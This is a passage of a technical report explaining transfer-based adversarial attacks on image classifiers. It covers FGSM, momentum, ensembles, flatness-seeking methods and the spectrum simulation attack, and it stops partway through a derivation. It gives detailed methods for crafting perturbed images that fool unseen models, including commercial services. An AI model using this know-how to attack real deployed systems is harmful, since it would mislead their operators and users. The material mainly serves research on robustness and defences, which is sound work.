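# Transfer-based black-box adversarial attacks: spectrum simulation, gradient weighting and SSA-CWA

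## What is a transfer-based attack?

A transfer-based attack tries to make a machine-learning model err using an input designed without access to that model. The attacker takes a different model that performs the same task, often one that anyone can download, and alters an image slightly until that model misclassifies it. The attacker then submits the altered image to the target model. If the target also errs, the attack has transferred.

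The altered image is an *adversarial example*, an input changed so slightly that a person sees little or no difference, yet a model gets it wrong. The model that the attacker can inspect is the *surrogate*, the model under attack is the *victim*, and *transferability* is how well adversarial examples built on surrogates fool victims. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a photograph one label from a fixed list, usually the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

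### The loss, its gradient and the limit on each pixel

An image classifier computes a probability for each possible label. The loss, written $J(x, y)$ for an image $x$ with correct label $y$, measures how far the output is from the right answer. It is usually cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the image's pixels to raise it.

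The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, has one number for each colour value in the image, or 150,528 numbers for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A slight increase in a colour value raises the loss if its number is positive, and a slight decrease raises the loss if the number is negative. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's parameters, so an attacker who lacks the victim's parameters uses a surrogate.

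Without some restriction the attacker could simply paint a different picture. The literature therefore caps the change to every pixel value at a perturbation limit, epsilon:

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The expression $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the customary limit on the change is 16. A value of 120 can then end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 16/255, or roughly 0.063.

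The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that these small changes can add up to a large change in the output. A linear model multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs, $m$ at 0.001 and epsilon at 16/255, the shift is about 9.4. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Their best-known picture needed a change of only one level per pixel, so a limit of sixteen is generous, and people may notice changes that stay within it.

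### What the attacker knows and does

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and follows its gradient directly. All other attacks are black-box. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, groups them by what the attacker and victim exchange.

Query-based attacks submit many versions of an image to the victim model and use its outputs to guide the attack. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can start from the clean image and use changes in those probabilities to find edits that cause a misclassification. If the model returns only a label, the attacker starts from an image that it already misclassifies and moves that image step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

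In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes the image entirely offline, on the surrogate, and sends it to the victim only once it is finished. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses the term "one-shot" for this condition, in which the attacker gets no feedback and so cannot revise the image.

Some attacks combine queries with transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues queried the victim for labels and used them to train their own surrogate. After 800 queries, their adversarial examples fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively. The surrogate can also be a different kind of model from the victim. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the same group found that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, could serve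 as surrogates for every technique they studied except decision trees. The attacks covered in this report use ready-made surrogates and don't query the victim.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong one. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance, such as "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug, and lowers the loss for that label. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer because two models may both misclassify an image but give it different wrong labels.

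The standard measure is the attack success rate. For an untargeted attack on a victim $f$, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark, define it over a set $A$ of adversarial examples as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i\right)$$

which is the share of the examples that the victim gets wrong. If 488 out of 1,000 images fool the victim, the rate is 48.8%. For a targeted attack only the chosen label counts. The denominator varies, however. The "fooling rate" that Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) define in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* counts only the examples that fooled the surrogate in the first place. If 900 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate and 450 of those go on to fool the victim, with no others doing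 so, the first measure gives 45% and the second 50%.

### From the first adversarial examples to momentum

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who used a general-purpose optimiser in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* to find the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They also found the first evidence of transfer. They built adversarial examples from handwritten digits for one small network and tested them on a slightly smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them. In the opposite direction, the rate was 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Many examples also fooled networks trained on a separate set of digits, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

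That optimiser was slow. Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The attack changes every pixel value by the maximum amount allowed, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel. If the loss were linear in the pixel values near the image, no other change within the limit would raise it more. The loss of a real network is not linear, so a large step can overshoot.

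Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), took several small steps and recomputed the gradient at each. This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, commonly epsilon divided by the number of iterations $T$, and Clip brings any value outside the limit back within it. The same paper showed that a classifier still mislabeled many adversarial images when they were captured with a phone camera.

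Most earlier tests of transfer used small images such as handwritten digits. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used ImageNet, with five networks and 100 photographs. Untargeted attacks transferred easily. Images optimised against one network reduced the accuracy of the others to between 5% and 39%. Targeted attacks rarely transferred, and another network gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time. The researchers then optimised images against four networks together, by averaging the networks' output probabilities, and tested the images on the fifth. Depending on which network was held out, it gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images. The rates were highest for the three ResNets, each of which had two close relatives among the four attacked networks. For the other two networks, the rates were 24% and 11%.

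Liu and colleagues also tested Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged its labels to be close to the target for 18% of the targeted images built on four networks, against 2% of those built on one. The changes to the images were large, with a root-mean-square change per pixel value of about 23 levels for a single surrogate and 30 for the targeted ensemble. The later limit of 16 keeps this figure at or below 16, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in later work.

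By 2017 there was an awkward trade-off. Iterative FGSM fooled the surrogate almost every time but transferred worse than the cruder single step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, put this down to overfitting: the small greedy steps lead into a spot that is peculiar to the surrogate. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps according to its sign:

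$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

The total starts at zero. The method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which puts all iterations on the same scale and prevents an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. With $\mu = 0$, the method is plain iterative FGSM. The value that worked best was $\mu = 1$, which keeps every past gradient at full weight.

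To illustrate the effect, suppose an image has only two pixels, A with value 120 and B with value 200. Let epsilon be 16, $T$ be 10 and $\mu$ be 1, so the step size is 1.6. The gradients below are invented, and each pair lists A first.

| Step | Gradient | After division | Running total $g$ | New pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03, −0.01 | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.75, −0.25 | 121.6, 198.4 |
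| 2 | −0.02, −0.03 | −0.40, −0.60 | +0.35, −0.85 | 123.2, 196.8 |

At the second step the gradient for A is negative, so iterative FGSM would move A back to 120. In MI-FGSM, the earlier +0.75 outweighs the new −0.40, so the total stays positive and A keeps rising. The update uses only the sign of the total, so both pixels shift by 1.6 at each step. Ten steps upward from 120 would bring A to 136, the highest value allowed, which single-step FGSM would have reached immediately.

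Dong and colleagues tested the three methods on 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly, with epsilon at 16 and ten iterations for the two iterative attacks. With a network called Inception v3 as the surrogate, they obtained these untargeted success rates:

| Method | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
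| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

Momentum roughly doubled the iterative attack's transfer rate, but momentum's advantage over a single-step attack depends more on the models. When Wang and colleagues reran the methods with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, iterative FGSM again came last, but the momentum version, MI-FGSM, beat single-step FGSM by only 57.9% to 54.6% on VGG-16 and 14.5% to 11.9% on a vision transformer, a newer kind of architecture.

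Adding surrogates helped more. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities) of three networks and reached a success rate of 87.9% against Inception v3, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. The attacks were less successful against models that had undergone adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Even with six surrogates, the success rate against these models was between 23.3% and 40.3%. The group combined momentum and ensembles to win both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. New methods have usually built on MI-FGSM since then. For example, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still starts from the same three formulas.

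### Three ways to improve transfer, and the names

The first approach is to use a better update rule, such as momentum, to turn gradients into steps. The second is to compute the gradient on transformed copies of the image. Xie and colleagues did this early on in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), with random resizing and padding. The third is to use several surrogates, as Liu and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues list three further classes, which alter the loss function, alter the surrogate's internal computation or train a separate network to produce the perturbations. The first three approaches act at different points of the same loop, so an attacker can combine them, for instance by averaging gradients over $N$ copies of the image and $n$ surrogates before each momentum step.

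*Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), which uses transformed copies of an image made by randomly rescaling its frequencies. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the common weakness attack (CWA), which uses an ensemble of models. SSA-CWA is CWA with its gradients computed by SSA.

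Some of the names are confusing. Long and colleagues call SSA combined with iterative FGSM S²I-FGSM, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues lists SSA as SSM, for spectrum simulation method. The W in CWA stands for weakness, not weight, although ensemble attacks often weight their surrogates. CWA is also short for Component-Wise Augmentation, a method unrelated to the CWA in this report, which Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Augmentation Method*. It cuts the image into blocks, rescales them and rotates a few, so it is a transformed-copies method like SSA. Some papers call surrogates "substitute" models and victims "target" models, though the target in a targeted attack is a label.

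## Why does an image built to fool one model fool another?

The same altered photograph may fool two classifiers that have different architectures and share no parameters. Random noise of the same size usually fools neither, so the perturbation must act on something the two have in common. Researchers have looked for this common factor in the patterns that models learn from their training data and in the models' gradients. Some adversarial examples also transfer better than others built on the same surrogate, and the leading explanation is the shape of the loss around the finished image.

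### Shared features

Training rewards a classifier for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that photographs contain many faint patterns of this kind and that adversarial perturbations work by changing them. For a problem with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

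$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but a small perturbation can reverse the feature's association with that label. Two models trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both.

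To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled, made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each training image, they picked a new label at random, altered the image slightly until a standard network predicted that label, and recorded the label as correct. A dog altered towards "cat" still looks like a dog, but it is labelled a cat in the new training set. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

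The perturbation might also slightly strengthen visible features of the new label. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment guards against it by using the true label to determine the new one, so that, for example, every dog is labelled a cat. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to call dogs cats and do badly on ordinary photographs, but the accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the second.

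Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the second kind of set, using perturbations built on a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This is the most direct evidence that shared features cause transfer, though it is a correlation across only five architectures. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and networks trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. His result fits the shared-features explanation of transfer, but it also means that some adversarial examples don't depend on non-robust features.

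The two kinds of feature may be less separate than their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that networks entangle them, so a perturbation that looks like noise can still be related to features a person would recognise.

### Aligned gradients and smooth losses

An attacker works with gradients and never handles features directly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, calculated how much a surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss. Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient and $g$ the victim's, and suppose that the victim's loss is roughly linear near the image. If the attacker moves the image a distance $r$ along $\hat g$, the victim's loss rises by

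$$\Delta J \approx r\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = r\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. An attacker with access to the victim would follow $g$ itself and gain $r\|g\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that transfers. The length of $g$ depends on the victim alone, so some victims are easier to fool whatever the surrogate.

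When the change to each pixel is limited, the attacker uses only the signs of $\hat g$. Changing a pixel raises the victim's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it if they don't. If all the entries of $g$ have the same size, and the signs agree for 55% of pixels and disagree for 45%, the transferred attack achieves 10% of the white-box gain. In the earlier linear example, that would still shift the output by 0.94, compared with 9.4 for a white-box attack.

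Demontis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on how much the surrogate's loss would change if it were retrained on a different sample of the same data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack may be exploiting an accident of one training run. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier on handwritten eights and nines and on Android apps, some of them malware. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's and target's gradients were more closely aligned, and the simpler versions usually made better surrogates, even with a fifth of the training data. However, the neural networks had only two hidden layers, so the advantage of simple surrogates may not extend to ImageNet models.

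The formula uses the gradient at the original image, but a perturbation covers some distance and the gradient may turn along the way. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, dealt with this by assuming that both models are smooth, meaning that

$$\|\nabla_x J(x_1, y) - \nabla_x J(x_2, y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

for any two inputs. A small $\beta$ means that the gradient changes slowly. They proved a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a targeted attack transfers. The lower bound has roughly the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$, where $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input. $C$ and $k$ depend on the separate models and on how well the attack works on the surrogate. The upper bound rises with the largest cosine.

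Reducing $\beta$ raises the lower bound and lowers the upper one. Smoothness therefore makes gradient similarity a better guide to whether an attack will transfer, rather than simply making transfer easier. Without smoothness, dissimilar gradients offer a defender little protection. Two models can have jagged decision boundaries that nearly coincide while their gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere, and a perturbation that crosses one boundary will probably cross the other. Both bounds use extreme values over all possible inputs, so they are more useful for identifying which factors affect transfer than for predicting a success rate.

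### The analogy with generalisation

Shared features and aligned gradients explain why transfer is possible. To explain why one attack transfers better than another on the same surrogate, many researchers compare building an adversarial example to training a model, with the pixels corresponding to the model's parameters. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases its attack on this comparison.

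| Training a model | Building an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Pixels of the adversarial example |
| Training data | Surrogate models |
| New data | Victim models |
| Good results on training data, poor results on new data | High success on the surrogate, low success on victims |
| More training data | More surrogates |
| Altered copies of training data | Transformed copies of the image |

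The last row is almost literally true. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe a method that divides all pixel values by two, four and so on. This rescaling barely changes a classifier's loss, so adding it to the classifier gives a slightly different model that performs the same task. An attacker with one surrogate can get several this way, although they are all closely related.

The analogy between surrogate models and training examples has limits. A training set may contain a million examples, while an attacker often has one surrogate and rarely more than a handful. We usually expect a model to do well on new data because that data comes from the same source as the training data. But attackers use whatever surrogates are convenient to download, which are not a random sample of the models they might face. The victim may have a different architecture or a defence that none of the surrogates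 has. For example, adding a tenth ResNet to nine others might do little for an attack on a vision transformer.

### Overfitting in a 2026 benchmark

The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 can be used to look for overfitting under uniform conditions. They built adversarial examples from 1,000 images on a ResNet-50, with epsilon at 16/255 and, for iterative untargeted attacks, ten iterations with a step size of 1.6/255. They then tested the examples on five defences and eight standard models, of which four are convolutional networks (the ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four are vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The defences are an adversarially trained model, a method that adds random noise to the input, and three methods that try to clean the image before classifying it.

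The published averages cover all 13 models and defences, including the surrogate. The last column below leaves the surrogate out.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average of all 13 | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 38.3% | 33.1% |

Iterative FGSM doubles the success rate of single-step FGSM on the surrogate but does worse on almost every other model. On Inception v3, for example, its success rate is 17.7%, against 32.8% for FGSM. Dong and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting. Including the surrogate in the average hides much of the effect, because it reduces the gap between the two attacks from 7 points to 2.6.

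Overfitting may be only part of the explanation, because the attacks also differ in how far they move the pixels. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value to the perturbation limit, while in iterative FGSM a value that reverses direction even once ends up short of it. Momentum makes reversals rarer, so MI-FGSM's perturbations are probably larger as well as less specialised to the source model. The success rates alone don't separate the two effects.

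### Flat solutions

Model parameters tend to work better on new data if the loss around them is flat, so that small changes to the parameters make little difference. Similarly, the claim for attacks is that an adversarial example transfers better if the loss stays high when its pixels change slightly. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, reasoned that replacing the surrogate with another model changes the loss surface. An image on a narrow peak may then no longer have a high loss, while an image on a broad plateau probably still does. This argument works best if the victim's loss surface resembles a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, which is more plausible for two ResNets than for a ResNet and a transformer.

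Their attack, RAP, looks for an image whose loss is high even at the worst point nearby:

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\|u\|_\infty \le \rho} J(x' + u, y)$$

Here $x'$ must stay within epsilon of the original image, and $\rho$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. At each iteration, RAP runs a small attack in reverse to find the $u$ that most reduces the loss. It then updates the image using the gradient at that point.

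The attack by Ge and colleagues, PGN (penalising gradient norm), instead subtracts a penalty for steepness. At a random point $z$ near the current image, it tries to increase $J(z, y) - \lambda\|\nabla J(z, y)\|_2$. The exact gradient of the penalty requires second derivatives, which are expensive to compute, so PGN estimates it from a second ordinary gradient. It takes a short step of length $\alpha$ downhill from $z$ to a point $z^*$ and combines the gradients at the two points:

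$$g = (1 - \delta)\,\nabla J(z, y) + \delta\,\nabla J(z^*, y), \qquad \delta = \lambda / \alpha$$

The penalty depends on how quickly the slope is changing, which PGN estimates from the difference between the two gradients. The best value of $\delta$ was 0.5, which weights the two gradients equally. In each iteration, PGN repeats the calculation at 20 random points, averages the results and takes a momentum step. Ten iterations require 400 gradients per image.

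*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of the attack now called MEF, for maximin expected flatness. The attack also samples 20 neighbours, and it seeks a high average loss with a low standard deviation among them. Before computing each gradient, it shifts the neighbour slightly towards where the objective should be lower, so that the sample includes points where the attack is weaker. It estimates the shift's direction from gradients computed in earlier iterations, so the shift needs no extra gradient computation. Qiu and colleagues showed that RAP is the special case with a single neighbour, and that PGN approximates the case without the shift.

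All three beat MI-FGSM by a wide margin in the benchmark. The table also includes VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using the gradients at random nearby points but has no explicit flatness term. The gradient counts come from Qiu and colleagues, whose settings may differ from the benchmark's.

| Attack | Explicit aim of flatness | Gradients per image | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | No | 10 | 38.3% |
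| VMI-FGSM | No | 200 | 52.7% |
| RAP | Yes | 2,500 to 3,100 | 53.6% |
| PGN | Yes | 400 | 70.6% |
| MEF | Yes | 200 | 77.5% |

### Does flatness cause the gain?

Qiu and colleagues measured flatness directly for nine attacks, using 100 images and two surrogates. Their two measures were the standard deviation of the loss at random points around the adversarial example and the average slope of the loss. Flatter examples transferred better on both measures. The reported rank correlations run from −0.87 to −1, where −1 means that the flatness and transfer rankings match perfectly, but the published figures behind the −1 give −0.95.

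These correlations are strong, but the nine attacks differ in much more than flatness, and there are exceptions. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the slope was 0.065 around RAP's examples and 0.349 around VMI-FGSM's. RAP's examples were about five times flatter by this measure, yet the two attacks transferred almost equally well, at 79.6% and 79.3%. PGN's examples were steeper than RAP's, at 0.100, but transferred at 89.4%. If a low slope mattered most, RAP should have transferred much better.

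The number of gradients doesn't explain the ranking either, since RAP uses the most by far. PGN, MEF and VMI-FGSM all combine gradients from many neighbours before each step, whereas RAP uses most of its gradients to find one bad neighbour and then updates the image using the gradient there.

Ge and colleagues ran experiments that come close to separating the penalty from the sampling. When they added the penalty to MI-FGSM without sampling any neighbours, the average success rate on six victims rose only from 33.9% to 37.7%. In another test they kept the 20 neighbours and shrank the step between $z$ and $z^*$ to almost nothing. The two gradients then become nearly identical and the penalty all but disappears. They describe the result as a return to MI-FGSM, but it still averages over neighbours, and its success rates are far higher than those of MI-FGSM:

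| Victim | MI-FGSM | 20 neighbours, almost no penalty | Full PGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 51.0% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 45.8% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The MI-FGSM figures come from a separate run with the same surrogate, Inception v3, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. On Inception v4, sampling accounts for about 34 of the 41 points that PGN gains, and the penalty accounts for the other six or so. Success was lowest with one neighbour, rose quickly until about 12, and then levelled off.

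Two other attacks in the benchmark fit this pattern. GNP penalises steep gradients but, as Wang and colleagues describe it, does not sample neighbours, and it averages 43.6%. GRA, which averages gradients over neighbours without penalising steepness, reaches 67.9%. GRA also adjusts its steps when gradient signs fluctuate, so the difference may not be due to neighbour averaging alone.

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from sampling neighbours, but that doesn't rule out flatness as the reason sampling works. For random shifts $u_1, \dots, u_N$,

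$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla J(x' + u_i, y) = \nabla \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x' + u_i, y)\right]$$

so an attack that follows the average gradient is climbing the average loss of the neighbourhood. A narrow peak adds little to that average, and the attack will tend towards broad high regions even without a penalty. Averaging could also help in a different way, by cancelling fine detail in the surrogate's gradient that the victim doesn't share and so bringing the two gradients into closer alignment. An experiment that measured both flatness and alignment while varying only the number of neighbours could help to distinguish these explanations.

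Ge and colleagues state their flatness hypothesis for small neighbourhoods, but PGN worked best against standard models when it sampled up to 48 levels away per pixel value, three times the largest change the attacker may make to the image (epsilon). They and Qiu and colleagues both acknowledge that no theory yet explains why flatness should improve transfer. The common weakness attack also seeks flat solutions, based on a separate argument about ensembles.

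## How does the spectrum simulation attack work, and does it need the frequency domain?

Like PGN and MEF, the spectrum simulation attack (SSA) averages gradients over altered copies of the image, but it makes the copies by strengthening some of the image's frequencies and weakening others. Long and colleagues reasoned that different models rely on similar regions of an image but different frequencies, so rescaling the frequencies should imitate a change of model. SSA transfers far better than MI-FGSM, but the frequencies may not be the reason, since several attacks that bend, resize or rearrange the image now have higher success rates.

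### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. Slow waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves describe edges, texture and grain. Take one colour channel with $w$ rows and $w$ columns. In the form printed in *LEA2* (2023), the weight of the wave with vertical frequency $k$ and horizontal frequency $l$ is

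$$V_{k,l} = c_k c_l \sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\sum_{j=0}^{w-1} x_{i,j}\,\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{w}\left(i+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{w}\left(j+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)l\right]$$

where $c_0 = \sqrt{1/w}$ and every other $c_k = \sqrt{2/w}$. These weights are the DCT coefficients. There are as many of them as there are pixels, and the inverse transform recovers the image exactly. The constants also ensure that the squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the pixel values.

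In a two-by-two-pixel image, each coefficient is half of a sum or difference of pixel values. If the top row is 0.8 and 0.6 and the bottom row is 0.4 and 0.2, half the sum of all four pixels is 1.0. This is the zero-frequency coefficient, which measures overall brightness. Half the difference between the left and right columns is 0.2, and half the difference between the top and bottom rows is 0.4. The last coefficient compares the two diagonals, which have equal sums here, so it is 0.

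### The spectrum saliency map

To see which frequencies a model relies on, Long and colleagues take the gradient of the loss with respect to the DCT coefficients instead of the pixels. They call the result the spectrum saliency map:

$$S = \frac{\partial J(\mathcal{D}^{-1}(V), y)}{\partial V}, \qquad V = \mathcal{D}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the DCT and $\mathcal{D}^{-1}$ is its inverse. If an entry of $S$ is far from zero, a slight change in the strength of the corresponding wave would change the loss a lot. Because the DCT preserves lengths and angles, $S$ equals $\mathcal{D}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$, the DCT of the pixel gradient. $S$ therefore holds the same information as the pixel gradient, arranged by frequency instead of position.

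Long and colleagues averaged these maps over all their test images for three normally trained networks and one adversarially trained network, and the four averaged maps looked clearly different. They then averaged maps over five SSA copies of each image. The averaged map covered nearly all the areas that stood out in the other models' maps, while maps from copies made by two older methods covered less. They compared the maps by eye, and a map that was bright everywhere would also cover all the others.

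They also flipped an image from left to right. The pixel gradient changed greatly but the frequency map changed little, so they concluded that comparing models by position is unreliable. However, a flip only reverses the sign of every second column of the image's DCT coefficients and leaves their sizes unchanged. Some of the stability therefore comes from the transform, not the models.

### Making the copies

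SSA makes each copy with the transformation

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\left(\mathcal{D}(x + \xi) \odot M\right)$$

where $\xi$ is random noise, $M$ is a matrix of random factors and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. With the standard settings, one copy takes five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the current adversarial image, with a standard deviation of 16 levels (the same as epsilon).
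2. Take the DCT of each colour channel.
3. Multiply each coefficient by its own random factor, drawn evenly from the range $1-\rho$ to $1+\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the factors run from 0.5 to 1.5.
4. Invert the DCT to get an ordinary image.
5. Run the surrogate on this copy and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current adversarial image.

SSA does this for $N = 20$ copies, each with fresh noise and factors, and averages the gradients. It then uses the average to take an ordinary iterative FGSM step. Over $T = 10$ iterations, SSA computes 200 gradients, while MI-FGSM computes 10. An attacker can combine the two methods by feeding SSA's average gradient into MI-FGSM's running total.

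Long and colleagues found that the transforms took about 0.6 seconds per image, which was 15% of the total time with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate and 32% with the faster Inception v3.

The two-by-two image shows what the factors do if we leave out the noise:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| DCT coefficients | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
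| Random factors | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Rescaled coefficients | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0 |
| New pixels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The new top-left pixel is half of 1.2 + 0.14 + 0.36 + 0, or 0.85. The average brightness rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because the zero-frequency coefficient was multiplied by 1.2. The contrast between left and right falls from 0.2 to 0.14. The factor of 1.4 has no effect because its coefficient was zero.

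In a photograph, the low-frequency waves have by far the largest coefficients, so multiplying all the coefficients by factors from the same range changes these the most. The copies in Long and colleagues' illustrations look like the original with altered colours, and the objects are still easy to recognise.

### What averaging does to the gradient

The random factors affect the gradient as well as the image. Let $G$ be the surrogate's gradient with respect to the pixels of the copy. If the current image changes by a small amount $\Delta$, each coefficient of the copy changes by the matching coefficient of $\Delta$ times its random factor. The loss then changes by

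$$\sum_{k,l} \mathcal{D}(G)_{k,l}\; M_{k,l}\; \mathcal{D}(\Delta)_{k,l}$$

and the gradient with respect to the current image must therefore satisfy

$$\mathcal{D}\left(\nabla_x J(\mathcal{T}(x), y)\right) = M \odot \mathcal{D}(G)$$

The returned gradient is $G$ with each frequency scaled by the factor that SSA applied to that frequency of the image. In the example above, a top-right coefficient of −0.2 in $G$ would become −0.14 in the returned gradient. This follows the algorithm as printed. Code that took the gradient with respect to the copy would return $G$ unscaled.

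The factors average to 1. If the loss were linear, $G$ would be the same for every copy, and averaging over many copies would restore the plain gradient. With 20 copies, the average factor for a given frequency typically differs from 1 by about 0.065, so SSA would amount to iterative FGSM with slightly noisy gradients and twenty times the computation. Its advantage must therefore come from the nonlinearity of the loss, which makes $G$ differ between copies.

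Mild curvature is not enough to explain a large gain. Suppose that the loss depends on a single coefficient $v$ as $J = av + \tfrac{1}{2}hv^2$. The plain gradient is $a + hv$. A copy with factor $m$ returns $m(a + hmv)$, and the average over all factors is

$$a + hv\left(1 + \frac{\rho^2}{3}\right)$$

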